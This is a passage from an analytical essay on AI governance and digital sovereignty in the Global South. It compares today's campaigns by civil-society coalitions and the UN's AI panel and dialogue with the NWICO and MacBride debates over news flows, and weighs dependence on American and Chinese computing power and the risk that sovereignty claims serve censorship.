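Hamelink had made a similar case for treating information as a national resource. But a company can copy data without taking it away from anyone, so poorer countries mainly lack the computing power, skills and access needed to use it. Keeping data within their borders would achieve little without investment in all three. Singh seems to have recognised this, because he also proposed support for domestic companies, rules on data sharing and public or cooperative ownership of some platforms. He said twice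 that he did not want "digital de-globalisation".

The Just Net Coalition's manifesto, *Digital Justice*, sets out 16 principles based on much the same analysis. The coalition wants companies to process data close to where it originates and regulators to break up global monopolies and treat search engines and social networks as public utilities. Drivers on a taxi platform, or farmers on an agricultural one, would have economic rights over the data they produce and could have seats on the platform's board. The coalition would also let each "data-owning national community" decide the terms on which data crosses its borders.

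NWICO's advocates never settled who exercises a right that belongs to a community, and the manifesto has the same problem. Taxi drivers can elect a board representative, but a national community can usually act only through its government, and a government that controls the movement of data can use this power against its critics. The coalition does ask for strong constitutional protection against state abuse, which is more than most of NWICO's advocates offered.

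### Demands on the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement that UN members adopted in September 2024. Its five aims are to close digital divides, widen the benefits of the digital economy, protect human rights online, improve data governance and strengthen the international governance of AI. The Forum and IT for Change began lobbying for something more radical in early 2023.

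Their most specific proposal was a Digital Development Tax. It would require dominant digital companies to contribute according to their market share, and the registries that sell internet domain names to pay a fee. The money would go into a Digital Solidarity Fund to build public digital infrastructure in developing countries. The Forum did not cite the similar international levy suggested in an appendix to the MacBride Report.

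The Forum also wanted binding rules for AI. Companies would have to assess the risks of a system before and after its release, and accept national transparency rules before they could enter a market. It wanted a benefit-sharing scheme for data, modelled on the Nagoya Protocol, under which users of genetic resources share the gains with the countries that provide them. It gave the example of a Māori licence for language data, which requires anything made from the data to be available to the community that supplied it. *Global Digital Justice Forumʼs and IT for Changeʼs Statement to the Co-Facilitators* (2024) repeated these demands to the diplomats leading the negotiations.

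| Demand | What governments agreed in the Compact |
|---|---|
| Digital Development Tax on dominant companies | No tax |
| Dedicated public finance for infrastructure in the South | Reliance on markets for infrastructure; a general promise to build AI capacity in developing countries |
| Binding rules for large technology companies and AI | Appeals for transparency and corporate responsibility |
| Self-determination for communities and countries over their data | "Equitable and interoperable" data governance, with a UN working group to discuss it |
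| A UN mechanism in which governments make digital policy | An AI science panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither with power to make rules |

Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, who lead IT for Change, wrote in the same issue of WACC's journal that early drafts had hinted at public finance for infrastructure but the final text relied on "failed market mechanisms". They also complained that it left workers who label data or moderate content for AI companies dependent on those companies' goodwill. Rodríguez, Ó Siochrú and Singh blamed digital corporations and governments friendly to them for trimming the proposal, though they gave no details of the lobbying. Bot Populi was slightly less critical and credited the Compact with bringing southern hopes for digital sovereignty into the discussion. Overall, the Forum won recognition of the inequality it had described but almost none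 of the measures it had proposed.

### Governments or stakeholders

Civil society groups disagree about who should write the rules. At WSIS, governments left two routes open. One was the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss policy but cannot make it. The other was "enhanced cooperation", through which governments would develop international internet policy on an equal footing. According to Burch, the second route has been blocked since 2018, when the UN working group on it last met.

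In its 2023 submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked the UN to "unequivocally reject" multistakeholder governance in which companies take part on an "equal footing" with governments. It argued that a company should not help write the rules that govern it. Burch adds that large companies came to influence the IGF heavily and paid for some of civil society's contributions.

Singh made the sharpest argument for a body run by governments. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has an intergovernmental committee on digital policy that consults companies and civil society. In 2011 India proposed a very similar committee at the UN, and OECD members rejected it as an attempt at government control of the internet. The only real difference Singh saw was that India's committee would have been open to every country.

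Groups such as ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation, and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital rights groups, take the other side. In ARTICLE 19's *Call for Inputs* (2025), these two and eight other organisations listed the IGF among the main achievements of WSIS and said the process had shown how the multistakeholder approach works. Supporters of the approach generally argue that governments cannot make workable rules without the people who run the networks. They also fear that governments meeting alone would agree to more censorship and surveillance. NWICO's critics had the same fear, and Singh's comparison does not remove it, because most OECD members are democracies, while a UN committee would include governments that jail journalists and shut down the internet.

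The two camps overlap. Six organisations, including APC and WACC, belong both to the Forum and to the Global Digital Rights Coalition, which promotes the multistakeholder approach. The two coalitions jointly defended human rights language in the 2025 review of WSIS. The Forum also wants governments to consult civil society much more than they do now. It objects mainly to giving companies an equal part in decisions.

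The Forum has since become more willing to use existing institutions. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum calls for structural reforms* reports that the Forum supported renewing the IGF's mandate, provided that the IGF moved beyond "procedural multistakeholderism". In May 2026 the Forum asked the organisers of the UN's new AI dialogue to set up a multistakeholder advisory group like the IGF's and to reserve at least half of the speaking time for non-governmental participants. Companies would presumably get some of the advisory group's seats and some of the reserved speaking time.

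### Digital non-alignment

In February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Global Digital Justice Forum attacked the alliance between the American government and Silicon Valley in *The Johannesburg Communiqué for a Just Digital Future* (2025). The communiqué called a handful of Silicon Valley firms a "Broligarchy" and rejected a digital order run by "corporate greed and state control".

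Two months later the Global Digital Justice Forum published a call to action for WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of WSIS. The third of its four agendas was a just international economic order based on "digital non-alignment". A footnote in the French edition, *La justice numérique, maintenant !* (2025), defines the term as every country's freedom to make its own choices about technology, according to its interests and aspirations, without formally siding with or against a digital great power. The term almost certainly alludes to the Non-Aligned Movement, though the Forum did not mention it. The Forum also asked for a "right to communication for all", without mentioning MacBride.

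The Forum wanted an immediate end to the AI arms race and independent checks on AI with military uses before it is released. It argued that countries should be able to industrialise without locking themselves into one technological bloc, and that they would need international public money to build their own digital infrastructure. According to APC, more than 70 organisations and individuals endorsed the call. Digital Watch's *Centering People and Planet in the WSIS+20 and beyond* (2025) records that Gurumurthy presented it in Geneva that July at a session with government representatives and UN agencies.

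Non-alignment is harder in computing than it was in diplomacy. A government could decline to join either Cold War alliance, but it cannot run AI services without chips and data centres. Bot Populi's essay puts Africa's share of the world's data centre capacity at under 1 per cent and concludes that most of the world cannot catch up on the present path. It also describes American tariff threats against India and Brazil over their digital policies. Jan Pronk saw much the same trap in the old information order.

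About a week before the WSIS+20 negotiations ended in December 2025, the Global Digital Justice Forum and IT for Change complained that the latest draft contained no explicit commitment to tackle monopolies in the digital economy. They proposed a paragraph recognising digital sovereignty and the right to development as central to AI governance. They also wanted to restore WSIS wording that the international management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic". Governments settled on a compromise, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a report from DENIC, Germany's domain name registry. The agreed text gives governments an important role in the IGF's discussions and asks them to talk more with everyone else.

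### The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of the Compact's few concrete results, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Beforehand, the Forum issued a joint statement with the Global South Alliance, another network of civil society groups. CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation that belongs to the Forum, published the text. The two coalitions said AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". They reported that a handful of American and Chinese companies controlled over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, while the South supplied poorly paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water.

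The coalitions asked for a moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including social scoring and autonomous weapons, and for a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations. They also wanted a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory that many governments finance together. This publicly funded network of research centres would give developing countries access to computing power. It was perhaps their most practical proposal, because it addresses the shortage of computing power that limits what these countries can do with data sovereignty.

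The coalitions turned to climate negotiations to explain why richer countries should pay. Under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", every country shares a duty to act, but those that have done more damage and have more money must do more. The Forum had already drawn on the Nagoya Protocol, the precautionary principle and the Aarhus Convention on public participation, all from environmental law. These are more useful legal models than NWICO, which governments never turned into a treaty or even clearly defined. They also lack its association with state control of the press.

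More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary included the gap in AI access, the need for more capacity and infrastructure, human rights and multistakeholder engagement. Participants also discussed the concentration of power in a few technology companies, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Afterwards, the Forum, the Global South Alliance, the Global Digital Rights Coalition and two other coalitions published shared recommendations for future meetings. Governments are due to review the Compact in 2027.

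## Where the comparison between news flows and AI holds and where it fails

Campaigners for digital justice seldom explain how AI resembles the news system of the 1970s, so scholars and commentators have mostly made the comparison. *Past Debates Over Satellite Broadcasting Hold Lessons for Dialogues on AI* (Schoemaker, 2026), an essay in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, makes it most directly. Schoemaker likens the concentrated wire services to the few American and Chinese corporations that now control cloud computing, training data and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. In both periods, developing countries depended on systems they had not built. When they asked for sovereignty, opponents warned of censorship, and the debate narrowed to a choice between openness and control.

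Schoemaker thinks NWICO's supporters had the right concerns but the wrong model of governance. They put the dispute before a single intergovernmental body, which their opponents could lobby, discredit and finally abandon. He prefers many overlapping forums in which companies, engineers and civil society take part, like the UN's working group on data governance. He also wants a citizens' track at the AI dialogues and at the AI summit due in Switzerland in 2027. These changes might make the talks harder to wreck, but they would do little about the imbalance, since a seat in a working group doesn't provide computing power.

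Cong calls NWICO an "unfailure", Nils Gilman's word for a defeated programme that can still help people frame new demands. In Cong's account, the main thing to have survived is the doctrine of the free flow of information, from which the American idea of a free internet descends. It is therefore still worth asking who invokes this freedom, whose practices it justifies and who loses by it. These questions apply easily to AI because they concern political argument more than any particular technology.

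*Reinventing “Many Voices”* (Thussu, 2015), written before the present debate on AI, compares the media of the MacBride commissioners' time with those of 2015. Media were scarce when the commissioners wrote, but Thussu saw a glut. India had more than 300 million internet users, and Qatar's Al Jazeera English, Russia's RT and China's CCTV News competed with CNN and the BBC. Yet the United States was still the largest exporter of entertainment and information, and of the software and hardware that carried them. Its copyright industries, including software, earned $156 billion abroad in 2013. The number of voices had grown enormously in 35 years, but control of the software and hardware had changed much less. If AI follows the same course, which is only a guess, billions of people in poorer countries will use it without their governments gaining much say over how it works.

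### The companies behind Latin American news sites

In *Informational Sovereignty*, Ortiz-Freuler (2026) measured this kind of dependence at 18 leading news sites in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, chosen with the help of two regional experts. During one week in May 2024 he recorded who supplied 11 things that a site needs to publish, reach readers and earn money. Most of the data came from commercial databases, with some manual checks of the sites' source code.

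He looked for "points of control", places where a single company or government could interrupt the news before it reached the reader. Commercial risk depends on how concentrated a market is, how hard a supplier would be to replace, and whether it competes with the news sites for income. Half the sites, for instance, got the certificates that prove their identity to browsers from one American non-profit, Let's Encrypt, but he rated the commercial risk as low because a site can switch easily. Geopolitical risk depends on how many suppliers are subject to the same country's laws, because that country's government could order them to drop a customer.

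| Element | Concentration | Suppliers under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Google has 88–96% of the market in the six countries | All the leading companies |
| Content delivery networks (copies of a site stored near its readers) | Four suppliers share 85% | 65%; the rest under British law |
| Domain name servers (which translate web addresses into numbers) | Low commercial risk | 85%, plus 5.6% under Canadian law |
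| Identity certificates | Let's Encrypt serves half the sites | 100% |
| Advertising | Nearly all sites depend on Google's ad server | 100% |
| Payments | Ten sites take payments, many through several firms | 75%, counting close US allies |

Search engines brought the sites 44.4 per cent of their traffic on average, and social networks another 7.8 per cent. If the sites' readers use Google for the same share of their searches as other people in those countries, Google alone supplies about two fifths of the traffic. The study does not report this estimate, which combines two of its figures. Companies have already used their control over traffic in disputes over payment for news. Google removed Spanish outlets from Google News, and some lost 30 per cent of their traffic.

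Governments have used it too. In 2021 the United States ordered Verisign, an American company, to seize web addresses belonging to Iranian media. Verisign also serves one of the Uruguayan sites in the sample. In 2019, after new American sanctions, Amazon cut off Iranians, including civilians with no link to their government, from its cloud services.

These cases show that the danger is real for adversaries of the United States. They are weaker evidence about Argentina or Uruguay, and Ortiz-Freuler asks for later work to separate potential risks from probable and actual ones. His sample is small, some web hosting data is missing, and the study leaves out smaller outlets, mobile apps and undersea cables. It also has no comparison group. Canadian or German news sites might depend on American suppliers just as heavily, in which case the problem would be American dominance in general more than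 a legacy of colonial rule.

Still, the study supports the old argument about infrastructure. Ortiz-Freuler quotes the MacBride commissioners' view that "the structures of communication are no more neutral than the messages" they carry. A Latin American newspaper can now publish whatever it likes to the whole world, which few could do in 1980, but it still depends on foreign companies at almost every step.

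The study does not cover AI models. A similar survey of AI would have to find out which models newsrooms, hospitals and ministries use, whose computers run them, and how long switching to another model would take. The switching time matters most. Let's Encrypt had half its market but little power, and an AI company whose customers could change models in an afternoon would be in much the same position.

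### Who makes the demands

Governments led the campaign for NWICO. Today both governments and civil society groups make demands about AI, and they do not always want the same things. The G77 has been fairly cautious. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, asked for "full inclusion of developing countries" and help in building their capacity, according to the United Nations press summary *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (August 2025). The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, went further at the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, it asked governments to class AI training data as a "sovereign resource", set up a Global Fund on AI and make technology transfer mandatory.

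Treating training data as a sovereign resource resembles Hamelink's idea of information as a national resource, though the South Centre did not mention NWICO. In 2015, Gosovic's *New World Information Order, Internet and the Global South* urged developing countries to reread the MacBride Report and prepare a common position on the internet. Gosovic complained that at WSIS they had kept to the "digital divide", a subject that challenged nobody.

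Something similar may be happening with AI. The organisers of the Geneva Dialogue received over 1,500 written submissions before it began. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is useful, but it is also the demand rich countries can most easily meet with training courses and equipment, as they did after 1978.

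Developing countries have good reason to feel excluded. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's AI Advisory Body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the South, took part in none. The count leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, so it measures exclusion from smaller groups, not from all AI diplomacy. But richer countries do much of their work in those groups. In the 1970s, the Non-Aligned countries at least had a majority in UNESCO, where the main argument over news flows took place.

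Developing countries also have a model to copy in the European Union's rules on data and AI, while NWICO's supporters had none. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how these rules spread to other countries and reports critics' doubts that they suit the economies and regulators of poorer countries. By July 2025, thirteen African countries had AI strategies or draft policies, similar to what the MacBride commissioners had recommended for computing.

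The southern coalition is looser than it was. Costa Rica helped steer the resolution on the UN's AI panel through the General Assembly, and El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue. In June 2026 both countries joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips, minerals and AI. Tunisia, which took the demand for a new information order to UNESCO in 1976, abstained when the General Assembly appointed the AI panel in 2026.

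### What is scarce and who supplies it

Computing power is harder to share than news. Copying a story costs almost nothing once a journalist has written it, but a chip that is training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time. In the 1970s the shortage was of transmitters, cables and reporters, and the Non-Aligned countries could run a modest news exchange of their own. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in 2026 that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The UN's AI Advisory Body found that developing countries, presumably not including China, hosted none of the 100 largest clusters able to train large models.

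The comparison is weakest on China's role. Thussu points out that China had no member on the MacBride commission. Now its companies publish capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. In the 1970s an editor who distrusted the Western agencies could subscribe to TASS, but could not copy its network of correspondents. A government that downloads a model can keep using it after falling out with the supplier, though it still needs chips and depends on the supplier for the next version. Schoemaker groups American and Chinese corporations together as the new wire services and does not discuss this difference, which gives poorer countries a bargaining position they did not have with Reuters. The South Centre wants open-source AI for a related reason, to avoid "lock-in to any single tech ecosystem".

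China and the United States are both courting countries in the Global South. In Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. In June, 34 countries had joined the United States in a statement on the opportunities of AI. American officials have also adopted the word "sovereignty". At a summit in New Delhi in February, they offered "real AI sovereignty" built on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg of the State Department contrasted "innovation sovereignty" with the belief that a country should control every layer of its technology. The American offer resembles the one made at UNESCO in 1978, when the United States offered equipment and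 training instead of new rules.

A great power can withhold more from other countries now than it could during the debate over news flows. Western agencies could neglect or misreport a country, but a newspaper that lost one agency could subscribe to another. A tax office or hospital that lost the foreign model its software was built around would have to find another and test everything again. Cameron Kerry, Tanner and colleagues argued in July 2026 that an American embargo on Anthropic's latest models had damaged Washington's hopes of exporting AI. The risk that a supplier's government will cut off access gives customers a reason to look elsewhere, which probably limits how often governments will do this.

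### How the United States has treated the UN's work on AI

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus. The United States did not break that consensus, though on the same day it demanded a vote on another resolution and cast the only vote against it. The next month Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

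American opposition became formal on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios repeated in New Delhi eight days later that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

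The United States nevertheless sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Geneva Dialogue in July, where she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. In September, as world leaders met at the UN, President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). China, by contrast, was not opposed to international oversight within the UN (The Irish Times, 2026, *Are global controls needed for AI?*).

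An American exit would probably not affect the AI panel and the Dialogue as it affected UNESCO. UNESCO had its own members and budget, so the United States could leave and take away a quarter of the money. The panel and the Dialogue belong to the General Assembly, so the United States can boycott them but could leave them only by leaving the UN. It could also withhold its UN contributions, which might hurt the staff who support both bodies. So far its opposition has not stopped the work. The panel published its first report, and over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 non-governmental organisations and companies took part in Geneva, according to CADE.

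America's allies have not followed it this time. Britain left UNESCO a year after the United States did, but in February 2026 its delegate asked only that the AI panel agree on and publish its working methods. Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel.

Companies have also changed sides, at least in part. American newspapers cheered the departure from UNESCO. In September 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was due to brief the Security Council. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he and other company leaders had backed a call to slow AI development until safety work and independent oversight caught up. Their support covers safety oversight but not a tax on their revenue or compulsory technology transfer, the demands closest to NWICO.

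The American withdrawal in 1984 left UNESCO short of money, but it could still work in the countries that remained. American absence could do a different kind of damage to AI governance, because any UN rules that the United States ignored would leave out about three quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Axios (2025) also warned that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters.

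The new bodies are cautious. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. The Dialogue is also easy to end, since governments have so far agreed to hold only one more, in New York in May 2027.

### Sovereignty, censorship and domestic elites

Many advocates of digital sovereignty rely on the idea of data colonialism, which treats taking data from people and countries as a continuation of colonial extraction. Cong reports two objections to how governments use this idea. Liberal critics say sovereignty over data helps states to censor and to protect domestic companies from competition. Some left-wing critics say "national bourgeoisies" (local business elites) have borrowed anti-colonial language to get control of the data themselves.

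Some scholars apply the idea of data colonialism to people in rich and poor countries alike. If an American and an Indian user both lose control of their data to the same company, the company wrongs each of them, but it does not follow that the Indian government should have the data instead.

India also illustrates the objection about elites. Thussu describes how Reliance Industries, the country's biggest corporation, bought the news and entertainment group Network 18 in 2014 while building a mobile network. The next year, Reliance and other Indian companies pledged up to $71 billion for digital infrastructure. Thussu presents this as progress, and it was for people who had no connection. But a country hardly makes communication more democratic by replacing Google with a domestic company that owns both the network and the news.

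Defenders of sovereignty have a reasonable answer to the charge of censorship. Cong argues that many governments turned to sovereignty after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance and Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data, often out of concern for human rights and democratic accountability. Brazil's 2014 internet law makes foreign companies answer to Brazilian courts for data on Brazilians, wherever they store it. Such a law gives citizens somewhere to complain without necessarily giving officials power over what they read. Cong also sees a chance to move beyond NWICO's reliance on the state, because cities and other groups now claim control over data too.

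Ortiz-Freuler offers a narrower definition that may work better. He thinks full independence is probably out of reach for Latin America in the short term, and proposes that no single company or jurisdiction should be able to cut off the flow of information. He has American suppliers in mind, but a government that routed all its country's traffic through a state network would fail the same test. The test does little to answer the objection about elites, since several domestic monopolists could pass it together.

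In November 2026, researchers at the Xinhua Institute, a think tank belonging to China's state news agency, warned in a report on AI and the media of a widening AI divide between regions. They urged the world's news media to build "a new information and communication order" that was trustworthy and fair, a phrase that nearly repeats the name of the New World Information and Communication Order. Xinhua's *AI reshaping global media landscape, bringing opportunities and challenges* (2026) describes the report's release around a summit in Beijing attended by representatives from 112 countries and regions.

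The wording is so close to NWICO's that the echo is probably deliberate, though Xinhua's account mentions neither NWICO nor the MacBride Report. China is now one of the two main suppliers of AI, and its government censors the press at home, though it can fairly complain of American dominance in the technology. The institute asked news organisations to guard "digital rights and interests" but, in Xinhua's account, asked nothing of governments, whereas the MacBride commissioners had told governments to abolish censorship.
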